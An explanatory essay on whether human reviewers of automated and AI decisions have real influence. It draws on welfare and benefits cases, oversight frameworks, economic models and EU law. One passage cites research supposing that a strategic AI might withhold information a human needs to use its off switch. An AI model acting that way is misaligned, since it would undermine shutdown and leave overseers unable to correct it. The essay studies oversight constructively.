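# What people need in order to have real influence over AI decisions

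## Permission to decide and influence on the decision

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors an AI system and can step in when something goes wrong. Governments, companies and software makers usually provide it by giving someone the right to approve, change or stop the system's decisions. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, described the requirement for human oversight as a centrepiece of efforts worldwide to regulate government algorithms. The right to intervene does not guarantee that the person will affect the decisions, because that depends on the conditions in which they work.

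### A benefits office

A benefits office might use an AI system to find payments it should stop. Every morning the system lists claimants who, by its calculation, no longer qualify. A reviewer goes through the list. The office's rules allow her to override any recommendation, in which case the payment continues.

A benefits officer could spend a year with the right to override an AI system's recommendations and change nothing. The list of claimants whose payments the system recommends stopping may be so long that she can only click through it. She may see a name and a score but have no access to the claimant's file, so she can't tell whether a recommendation is correct. Her manager may question every override and never ask about an approval. Or the letters may go out and the payments stop overnight, before she has opened the list.

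A formal permission is a person's right to approve, change or stop an AI decision under a law, a policy or the settings of a piece of software. An override replaces or disregards what the AI system recommended or did. Real influence is the ability to change the outcome in practice when the person has reason to. A reviewer can approve a long run of correct recommendations without losing influence, but she lacks it if the system wrongly recommends stopping a payment and the payment stops anyway.

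### Three public offices

The office above is invented, but Poland's job centres resembled it. From 2014 they used a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could override the system, but early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, as the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch reported in *Poland*. The main reason was that clerks had too little time to weigh each case, though they also worried that their supervisors would hold an override against them if anyone later questioned it. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) adds in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, and that the system presented its results in a form that clerks found hard to check.

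A low rate of overrides proves little by itself, since reviewers have little reason to disagree with an accurate system. Staff in Poland do seem to have had reasons to disagree. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres considered the scoring useless in their daily work and 80% concluded that the system should change. All the centres had the same software and the same right to refuse its result, but they used it differently. AlgorithmWatch found that in many areas the computer in effect made the decision, while elsewhere staff treated its score as one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, traces the way staff oversee such systems to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, whereas earlier research had concentrated on the cognitive limits of the person doing the checking.

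The UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), sent some letters too early when it compared child benefit records with international travel data to find claimants who had moved abroad. The scheme used data matching, not AI, but an AI system would raise the same question about the order of the steps. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first looked for evidence that the claimant still had a job in the UK. They removed 12% of the matches, and those families never received a letter. When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it had to rely on temporary staff, judged the employment check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the enquiry. HMRC still suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, as it had in the pilot, so families whom an early check would have spared now lost their payments before the check took place.

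The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, estimated in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that 59% of the cases investigated in that rollout either proved eligible or dropped out because of employment checks, compared with 46% in the pilot. HMRC attributes the difference to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without further documents, so moving the employment check to the end may not explain all of it. Still, a check at the end could only restore a payment that had already stopped. For a second rollout in March 2026, HMRC put an employment check back at the start and gave claimants a month to respond before it suspended payments.

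Australia offers the clearest example of a right with no means of using it. Its Targeted Compliance Framework, which runs on a largely automated computer system, penalises job seekers who repeatedly fail to meet obligations such as attending appointments. Until April 2022, an official who found persistent failures and no reasonable excuse had to reduce or cancel the person's payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official could decide that cancellation was the wrong response, for instance because someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

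Nobody changed the software, so once an official recorded the failure, the system cancelled the payment automatically and the official had no chance to use the new discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people had lost their payments this way before the responsible department, DEWR, paused the cancellations in July 2024, and that the cancellations were unlawful. Officials had not considered the new question. DEWR explained that it had understood the amendment to reflect existing practice and so to require no change to its processes. It has since accepted all the recommendations in its *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025).

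The law entrusted these officials with deciding both whether a job seeker's excuse was reasonable and whether cancelling the payment was appropriate. They had real influence over the first decision, because the payment continued if they accepted the excuse, but none over the second. An assessment of influence therefore has to cover each decision a person is permitted to make, since a general statement that "an official decides" can hide a decision the official does not control.

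### Approving without deciding

Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without examining them. European guidelines quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) call this kind of oversight "a token gesture". Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, depended on it. The scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), many processed them without proper review, under internal policies and targets that prioritized volume over accuracy.

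Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can leave the same record of human approval as rubber-stamping, but the causes and remedies can differ. If a reviewer rubber-stamps cases because of a quota, removing the quota may lead her to start examining them. But a reviewer with automation bias may have plenty of time and the whole file, and still read it as confirmation of the system's output.

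In 2017, Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that rated suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) treats this as a classic case of automation bias. Frequent agreement is weak evidence of bias, since some of the ratings may have been right. More usefully, the EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, even if that person signs the decision.

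### In the loop, on the loop and in charge of the rules

Organisations can put a person "in the loop" or "on the loop" of an AI system. She is in the loop when a decision cannot take effect without her approval. In the benefits office, no payment stops until the reviewer agrees. She is on the loop when the system acts by itself while she watches and may step in. Payments then stop on schedule unless she prevents it.

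Being in the loop and being on the loop have different consequences when the reviewer does nothing. If a reviewer in the loop falls behind, claimants keep their money and the backlog grows, which may pressure her to clear it by approving the system's recommendations. If she is on the loop, those recommendations take effect without anyone examining them. Being on the loop also requires long periods of watching, which people are poorly suited to, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Their framework draws on psychology, law and computer science.

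Someone else sets the rules for using the system. In the benefits office, this might be the head of the service, who decides how certain the system must be before it recommends stopping a payment, which groups of claimants it should leave out, and whether the office uses it at all. Some guidelines call this position "in command". It carries influence that the reviewer lacks. If the system misreads the income of people with two part-time jobs, the reviewer can override individual recommendations, but the system will keep making the same mistake until someone changes or withdraws it.

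Gaube and colleagues similarly separate real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they cause harm, from systemic oversight, which looks at results over many cases and leads to retraining or redesign. They add a third layer, compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. One person may fill several of these roles, and people in one layer can alert those in another. A reviewer who has spotted the problem with part-time jobs therefore needs a way to reach someone who can fix it.

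People who oversee a whole system rather than single cases can have just as little influence. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

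### Reviewers, users of AI agents and people affected

A reviewer is someone an organisation assigns to check an AI system's outputs or actions and intervene when needed. The woman in the benefits office is a reviewer, and so were the Polish clerks.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by planning and taking a series of actions with software tools. A caseworker might ask one to collect a claimant's documents, compare them with the rules and draft a letter. She may be able to approve the agent's steps or halt it, but each action can build on earlier ones that she did not see. Some employers also require a more senior person's approval. Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to a Financial Times column that The Straits Times republished as *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.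 According to the column, agents also greatly increase the pace and volume of work that people still have to direct and review. A sign-off rule doesn't give senior engineers more time to read the changes.

People affected by an organisation's AI-supported decision, such as claimants, cannot override it themselves. They can object, send evidence or ask for a person to look again, so their influence depends on somebody else. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention as the work of a mediator with the competence and authority to potentially change the algorithm's output. If a claimant's objection reaches an official who lacks either, it cannot lead to a change.

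She may also give up before that point because the process takes too much effort. Many of the families in HMRC's first rollout received a 14-page letter with over 70 standard questions, and some said that trying to prove they qualified was difficult and stressful. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had not used its own customer service specialists to design the letters. The families were entitled to show that HMRC was wrong about them, but they had to do so while their payments were suspended.

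### False reassurance and misplaced blame

An office has a stronger reason to test its system if it knows the system runs unchecked than if it believes a reviewer will catch the mistakes. The EDPS warns that organisations may neglect thorough testing because they expect human checks to find any faults, and that the people affected may also assume someone will notice when the system fails. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Nicolas Spatola, 2026) describes the same risk among legislators, who may "confuse human presence with human judgment" when they make review their main safeguard.

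The column in The Straits Times goes further, arguing that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear lack of it. It offers no measurements to support this, and whether it is true probably depends on what the organisation would have done without the human. If the benefits office would have tested its system more carefully without a reviewer, having her there has made claimants less safe. If it would have run the system anyway, with no further checks, even a reviewer who catches an occasional error is an improvement.

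The reviewer also has something to lose, because when a family wrongly goes without its money, she is on record as having approved the decision. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone".

### Influence can be used badly

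Suppose the office fixes all of this, and the reviewer has the time, the file and her manager's support. She can still make a mistaken override, replacing a correct output with a wrong one, for example by keeping a payment running for a man who has moved abroad. The office loses money, and the man may later face a demand to repay it. Gaube and colleagues cite research in which human oversight itself introduced inaccuracies and biases. Their most demanding standard is that people should intervene only on the wrong outputs, and do so well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone.

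The EDPS defines oversight as "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of decisions. Real influence is a narrower idea that concerns whether a person can change the outcome, not whether she changes it for the better. Separating the two helps to identify why oversight fails, because a reviewer who cannot act needs different help from one who acts wrongly.

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS summarises, suggests that people can have permission to decide but little influence on the decision. In the experiment, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some of them with recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system was designed to reduce bias and another was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

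## The conditions for real influence and how they combine

The reviewer in the benefits office could lose her influence through a long list, a missing file, a suspicious manager or letters that went out overnight. Removing one obstacle may achieve nothing while another remains, so an organisation needs to know which conditions are necessary and how they depend on each other. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and call an overseer effective if and only if she meets all four.

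### Four conditions

A person has causal power if she can establish a "sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world". In the benefits office, the reviewer has causal power if the payment continues when she overrides a recommendation to stop it. The power needed depends on the task. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone who oversees a tool for assessing university applicants may only need the power to disregard its advice and report faults to the supplier.

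Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a control that makes no real difference. Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. The Australian officials who were legally free to spare a job seeker's payment had a pseudo-option, because the software cancelled the payment anyway. An unattractive option is still a real one. Few people would want to halt a whole production line for no reason, but the line would stop if they pressed the button. By the same test, a reviewer whose manager questions every override still has causal power as long as her overrides keep payments running, so better software would not solve her problem.

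Epistemic access means that overseers have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". An overseer has to know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. She can be unsure about a lot, as long as she knows enough to achieve her aim. A reviewer lacks epistemic access if she sees only a name and a score, or if she has the whole file but doesn't know that she may ask the claimant for more evidence.

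Self-control, in this definition, means that a person can decide on any course of action open to her and then follow through. It covers more than willpower. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. She lacks self-control through no fault of her own, and the remedy is to redesign the job. In their view, a worker who hits a stop button by reflex to save a colleague does have self-control, even though she had no time to deliberate.

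Someone with fitting intentions wants to do the job properly, which here means reducing risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could override the high rankings it gives to applicants of colour. Conflicts between roles can have similar but milder effects. A manager may have to prevent unfairness in hiring and also invite only the best candidates, and the system's scores may make these duties conflict. Sterz and colleagues also suggest that an overseer who must file a report after every override may accept a doubtful output if she thinks she could not explain her objection well.

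Sterz and colleagues equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Drawing on philosophical work on responsibility, they hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome exactly when she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to it. The racist overseer is therefore responsible for what he does but ineffective as a safeguard. He still has real influence, which requires the same three conditions but not good intentions. A reviewer who signs a decision she had no means of examining is not morally responsible for it, even if the office's records indicate otherwise. Sterz and colleagues caution against applying this definition in law, where the meaning of responsibility varies between fields.

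Sterz and colleagues leave competence off the list on purpose. They expect a competent person to be better at obtaining the knowledge she needs and using her powers well, so competence helps her meet the conditions without being one of them. Each condition is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough, arguing that no single threshold would suit every use of AI. This is reasonable, but two assessors could then agree on every fact about the benefits office and still disagree about whether the reviewer's knowledge is "sufficient".

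### A capable reviewer in an unworkable situation

Gaube and colleagues build on the four conditions but divide them differently. Kevin Baum and Markus Langer co-wrote both papers, so agreement between the papers is not independent confirmation.

Gaube and colleagues analyze monitoring by asking whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer detects it, and whether she interprets it correctly. They analyze intervention by separating her capability from the feasibility of the action. Capability covers her authority, skills, willingness to act, awareness of the situation and coordination with other people. Feasibility covers whether the action is available at that moment, whether it would address the risk, and how much effort, money or reputational damage it would involve.

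Suppose an override in the benefits office requires a 20-minute form, but the reviewer has two minutes per case. She has the authority and skill to object, and she wants to. Gaube and colleagues would call her capable and the intervention barely feasible. Under Sterz and colleagues' definitions, the override looks more like a real but unattractive option, although they accept that extreme time pressure can destroy causal power. Gaube and colleagues' division is more useful here because it directs attention to the form, whereas an office that looked only at the reviewer might give her training she doesn't need.

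The papers also differ over what makes oversight effective. Sterz and colleagues judge it by what the overseer has and wants, while Gaube and colleagues judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. A reviewer might meet all four conditions and still reduce no harm, for example because she replaces too many correct outputs with wrong ones.

### Control over the system as a whole

Philosophers developed a broader idea of control in the debate on autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a person "in the loop" may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They set out two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

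The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of human beings. Whether it does depends on how it would behave if those facts or reasons were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that successfully distinguished wolves from huskies, but relied on the snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a benefits system could use foreign bank transfers to identify people who have moved abroad. It could be right about most of them but wrong about a claimant whose relatives send her money from another country.

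The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise her own moral responsibility for its behaviour. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, stresses that naming somebody as responsible is not enough. For instance, after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, arbitrarily declaring the safety driver responsible would not have satisfied the condition. The responsible person needs suitable training and a system that allows her to act.

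Sterz and colleagues focus on the overseer, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider the system and everyone connected with it. The reasons that the system tracks may be those of a designer, a legislator or a policy-maker. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that control in this sense depends more on how well the system's behaviour matches human reasons than on a causal link between a controller and a machine. A benefits system could meet both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions by faithfully applying a policy that the head of the service understands and answers for, even if none of the reviewers' override buttons worked. The system could meet these conditions and still have bad goals, since they treat meaningful control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system.

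Tracking and tracing therefore cannot show whether a particular reviewer has real influence. They are better for finding faults that no reviewer can fix, such as a system that reaches the right decision about most claimants but for the wrong reasons.

### Formal and real authority

Economists described the gap between permission and influence long before modern AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Its examples include a company's board and its managers, and a thesis adviser and a student.

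Their model has a principal, who holds the formal authority, and an agent who works for her. They have to choose one of several projects or do nothing. At first all the projects look alike, and some would do serious damage. Each can try to find out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only he is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The agent therefore decides in effect with probability (1−E)e.

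Before the cost of her effort, the principal can expect

EB + (1−E)eαB

where B is what she gains from her favourite project, and α, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, is the fraction of B that she can expect when the agent's favourite goes ahead. Aghion and Tirole call α the congruence of their interests. When α is 1, his choice is as good for her as her own.

The principal has the right to overrule the agent in every case. Suppose she is informed in 10% of cases and he is informed in 95%, so E = 0.1 and e = 0.95. The agent then decides 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of cases, the principal decides 10%, and nothing happens in the remaining 4.5%.

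Following the agent can be sensible. If α is 0.9, the principal expects about 0.87B by doing so, but only 0.1B if she refuses every recommendation she has not checked. Close agreement also gives her less reason to check. Becoming informed adds (1−αe)B to her expected payoff, which is 0.145B when α is 0.9 but 0.81B when α is 0.2. A principal whose well-informed agent shares her aims may therefore rationally put little effort into supervision, so rubber-stamping can arise without laziness or automation bias. A large workload or an urgent deadline reduces her effort further.

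In the basic model, the agent's favourite project never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge in a footnote that the result depends on this assumption. If the project could leave the principal worse off, and the agent could supply evidence that she could verify, she would do better to withhold approval until he had ruled out the harmful projects. The benefits office is closer to this case, because wrongly stopping a family's payment is worse than leaving it alone. A reviewer who can't investigate every recommendation could still refuse to approve any that lacks specified evidence, such as proof that the office has checked for a job in the UK.

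Aghion and Tirole also consider a principal who can step in only after the agent has started, and who loses something by reversing his decision. She overrules him only when she would gain more than she would lose. A reviewer who can restore payments only after they have stopped faces a similar choice, so she may let smaller errors stand even if she notices them.

### Putting an AI system into the model

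Applying the model to AI is an interpretation. As *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out, theories of this kind largely predate modern AI and do not treat an AI system as one of the decision-makers. In the obvious reading, the reviewer is the principal and the AI system is the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, similarly treat a human as the principal and a robot as the agent. They infer that a robot's behaviour could depend on what it believes the human knows, and that a strategic robot might have reason to withhold the information she would need to use an off switch. They describe their ideas about such systems as speculative.

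According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a system can gain real authority without any strategy of its own when it proposes the options and frames the trade-offs, even if managers keep the final sign-off. The benefits reviewer, for example, chooses between stopping a payment and continuing it. If the screen never offers the option of asking the claimant a question first, she may not think of it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) adds that approval has substance only if the person can inspect evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate.

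Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, assign the roles differently. Their principal is an organisation with an AI system that finds the organisation's preferred project with probability E. The agent is a human worker, who chooses how much effort to put in and becomes informed with probability e. The better the AI, the less the worker gains from making an effort. In a simple version of the model where the AI has the final say, e equals 1−E. If the AI's chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the worker's chance of becoming informed falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

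Giving the worker the final say weakens this effect. If she values the AI's choice half as much as her own, the same improvement in the AI lowers her chance only from 0.75 to 0.55. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes do better by using a less reliable AI than it could build, because its staff stay more alert. This is a theoretical result about workers who weigh effort against private benefit, and it was not tested on real workers, but it gives a reason to doubt that a reviewer will stay as attentive when the system improves.

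*From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) offers another reading, in which the AI may have better information but the worker's judgement of context gives her real authority. These readings differ so much on the roles of the human and the AI that we can't assume a result from one holds in another.

Treating the reviewer as the principal also has a weakness. In the original model, an agent who knows nothing prefers to admit it and recommend doing nothing. An AI system may make a recommendation whether or not it has good grounds for one. In the example above, an uninformed reviewer who always follows the system's recommendation leaves 90% of decisions to it, instead of 85.5%. The extra 4.5% are the cases where the system has no good grounds for a recommendation and a reviewer would be most useful.

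### From a wrong recommendation to a correction

To estimate how many mistakes a reviewer will correct, it helps to follow one wrong recommendation through the office. She has to examine it, notice that it is wrong and object, and her objection has to take effect. The chance of a correction is

P(examined) × P(noticed) × P(objected) × P(took effect)

Each probability covers only the cases that passed the previous step. P(noticed) is the share of examined errors that she notices, and P(objected) is the share of noticed errors that she objects to.

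The steps correspond loosely to Sterz and colleagues' conditions. Self-control affects whether the reviewer attends to a case, epistemic access whether she notices the error, fitting intentions whether she objects, and causal power whether the objection works. But some obstacles affect several steps. Exhaustion, for example, can weaken her attention, her grasp of the case and her will to pursue it.

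Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations a week to stop payments, and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer examines all 1,000. She notices half of the errors, objects to 70% of those she notices, and succeeds with 80% of her objections. The chance of a correction is 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28, so she corrects 14 of the 50 errors. These figures are invented, but they show how ordinary losses at each step accumulate. Even if all four chances were 0.9, about a third of the errors would go uncorrected.

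| Step | Present chance | Corrections if the chance rises by 0.1 | Corrections if the step never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined | 1.0 | no room to rise | 14 |
| Noticed | 0.5 | 16.8 | 28 |
| Objected | 0.7 | 16 | 20 |
| Took effect | 0.8 | 15.75 | 17.5 |

The same increase in percentage points helps most at the weakest step. In this office the weakest step is noticing errors, and making the reviewer examine the cases more dutifully would add nothing. Cost also matters. Repairing a software fault might be cheaper than teaching staff to recognise subtle errors, so it could be better value even if the gain is smaller. A step that always fails has to be fixed first, because it reduces the product to zero, as the last step did for the Australian officials.

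### Counting the mistaken overrides

The reviewer also handles 950 correct recommendations. If she wrongly overrides 4% of them, she creates 38 new errors. Together with the 36 she failed to correct, the office has 74 errors a week, compared with 50 if it had followed every recommendation. If she noticed every system error but still made the 38 mistaken overrides, the office would have 60 errors. With the original 14 corrections, she would have to wrongly override fewer than about 1.5% of the correct recommendations to bring the total below 50.

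The office would see 52 successful overrides a week. Almost three-quarters would be mistakes, though the total might look like evidence of an active reviewer.

A wrongful stop and a wrongful payment count equally in the total, but one may be worse than the other. The reviewer's work would still do more good than harm if a wrongful stop were at least 2.7 times as bad as a wrongful payment. The office has to judge openly how bad each error is, because this can't be calculated.

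Some improvements help mistaken objections as much as justified ones. Suppose that 80% of both kinds now take effect. If the office fixed its procedures so that every objection took effect, corrections would rise from 14 to 17.5, but mistaken overrides would rise from 38 to 47.5, and total errors would rise to 80. Encouraging staff to object more often could have the same effect. To reduce total errors, the reviewer has to get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

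The count also depends on every recommendation being either right or wrong. Kozlovski argues that the reasons for and against an action do not always favour a single answer. Whether a claimant has moved abroad is a question of fact, but two careful officials may disagree about whether an excuse is reasonable without either being mistaken. An override in such a case cannot be counted as rejecting either a right recommendation or a wrong one.

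### When the steps affect one another

The table changes one chance and holds the others constant, but in practice changing one step can affect the others. The reviewer examines all 1,000 recommendations but notices only half of the errors, perhaps because she hurries. If she examined 600, chosen at random, and had time to notice 90% of the errors among them, she would correct about 15 instead of 14. Requiring someone to examine every case could therefore reduce the number of corrections.

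Later steps can also affect earlier ones. If the share of objections that take effect fell from 80% to 40% and nothing else changed, the reviewer would make 7 corrections. But she may see that her objections achieve little and raise only half as many, which would leave 3.5 corrections. If she also stopped reading the files closely, there would be even fewer. An office that measured only how often she objects might decide that she lacks courage, when the original problem was that fewer of her objections took effect.

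An average can also hide large differences between cases. Suppose that 25 of the 50 errors are obvious and 25 are subtle. The reviewer notices 90% of the obvious errors and objects to 75% of those she notices. She notices only 10% of the subtle ones and, being less certain, objects to 25% of those. Overall, she still notices half of the errors and objects to 70% of what she notices, so with 80% of her objections taking effect she again makes 14 corrections. On average, 13.5 of these concern obvious errors and 0.5 concern subtle ones. If the subtle errors fall mainly on people with two part-time jobs, her review gives those claimants almost no protection.

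## What the law requires of human review

Some laws restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, so an organisation can avoid the restriction by giving a person a real part in the decision. Other laws require an organisation to have a person oversee the machine. In both cases, a court or regulator has to distinguish reviewers who influence decisions from those who only sign them.

### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

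The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. A decision to stop a benefit payment would qualify. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

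Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a person. If the reviewer in the benefits office takes a real part in every decision, the article does not apply and the office needs no exception. But if a click from her counted as taking part, hardly any organisation would have to comply.

Europe's data protection authorities state in guidelines revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". A decision remains solely automated if someone routinely applies the system's output without any actual influence on the result. Whoever oversees the decision must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also expect organisations to record how far a human takes part, and at what stage.

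A benefits reviewer who sees only a name and a score would fail this test, whatever her formal powers, because she cannot consider the relevant data. A clerk in a Polish job centre whose manager prohibited overrides would have failed it because the clerk lacked authority.

A reviewer who has the authority, the skill and the file but still accepts nearly everything is harder to classify. Spain's police use an algorithm called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Given this figure, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) asks whether the officers exercise their own judgement. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default", under which the organisation should treat the system as if it were acting alone and build its oversight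 accordingly. This is advice on good practice, and the EDPS states that its paper offers no legal interpretation.

### Scores that others rely on

The reviewer and the system may belong to different organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A person refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at their score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

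The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The Court was concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its calculation, and the bank could not do so because it had never seen it. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person affected invokes it.

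Under the ruling, a loan officer's signature is not enough to show that a person made the decision, but the Court did not define how much reliance on a score is "strong". A bank that refuses 99 out of 100 applicants with low scores may be following the scores blindly, or its staff may have examined each application and agreed. Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, the difference would depend on the loan officer's powers and the information she considered, whereas the Court looked at how much the score determined the outcome. A careful loan officer might therefore satisfy the guidelines even if her bank drew strongly on the score. It is less clear how far the ruling applies beyond contracts, for instance to a benefits office that buys its risk scores from a supplier.

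### Two employees in Kraków

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. When the drivers went to court in the Netherlands, Uber said that people had made the decisions. A specialist team in Kraków had looked at the cases, and at least two employees had to agree before the company deactivated an account. The Amsterdam district court accepted this in 2021.

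In April 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal found that Uber had not shown the human involvement in its decisions to be much more than a purely symbolic act, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied. Uber's team had decided remotely, without hearing the drivers. Involving a second employee did not help Uber's case, because two people can also approve a machine's conclusion without examining it.

The appeal court expected Uber to prove that its reviewers had influenced its decisions. A benefits office in the same position would want to show which documents the reviewer opened, what she asked the claimant, and some cases in which she reached a different conclusion from the system. A log of approvals would not be enough. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

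### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU rules on data and technology. One change would have loosened Article 22, which lets a company rely on the contract exception only if the automated decision is necessary. Under the proposal, a company could do so even if a human could take the same decision. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy officer at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objected that necessity would then depend on how a company had designed its service. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argued that automation could become lawful "simply because the business model depends on it".

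Member states, which negotiate in the Council, appear to have resisted the change to Article 22. In March 2026, EDRi welcomed a Council compromise text that seemed to have dropped it (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament start only when its members have agreed their own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Until the two sides agree on a text, the 2018 wording stays in force.

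### What the AI Act expects a reviewer to be able to do

Adding a genuine reviewer can take an organisation's decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not take an AI system out of the "high-risk" category in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), involving a person makes no difference to how the Act classifies a system. The reason, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, is that a reviewer does not change the system's purpose or the area in which people use it. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, so the invented benefits office would fall under these rules.

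The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people who oversee the system must be "enabled", as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things.

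**Understand and monitor the system (a).** The overseer must understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. In the benefits office, for example, the overseer would need to know that the system misreads the income of people with two part-time jobs, and to notice that the morning list has suddenly doubled in length.

The Act requires that reviewers be able to remain aware of automation bias (b), especially when a system makes recommendations for people to decide on. This requirement is weaker than it looks, because a provider might try to meet it with an on-screen warning, and a reviewer can know about the bias and still give in to it.

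**Interpret the output correctly (c).** A score of 80 could mean an 80% chance that the claimant no longer qualifies, or only that 80% of claimants scored lower. A reviewer who confuses the two may stop payments on very weak evidence. The Act refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available" but does not prescribe any.

The overseer must be able to **disregard, override or reverse the output (d)** "in any particular situation", and to decide not to use the system at all. Reversing matters when the system has already acted. If it stopped a payment overnight, the reviewer needs some way to restore the payment.

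**Intervene or stop the system (e).** A "stop" button or similar procedure must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". For a factory robot, a safe state may be standing still. For the benefits system, it should mean that payments continue while staff investigate, since freezing all payments would harm every claimant.

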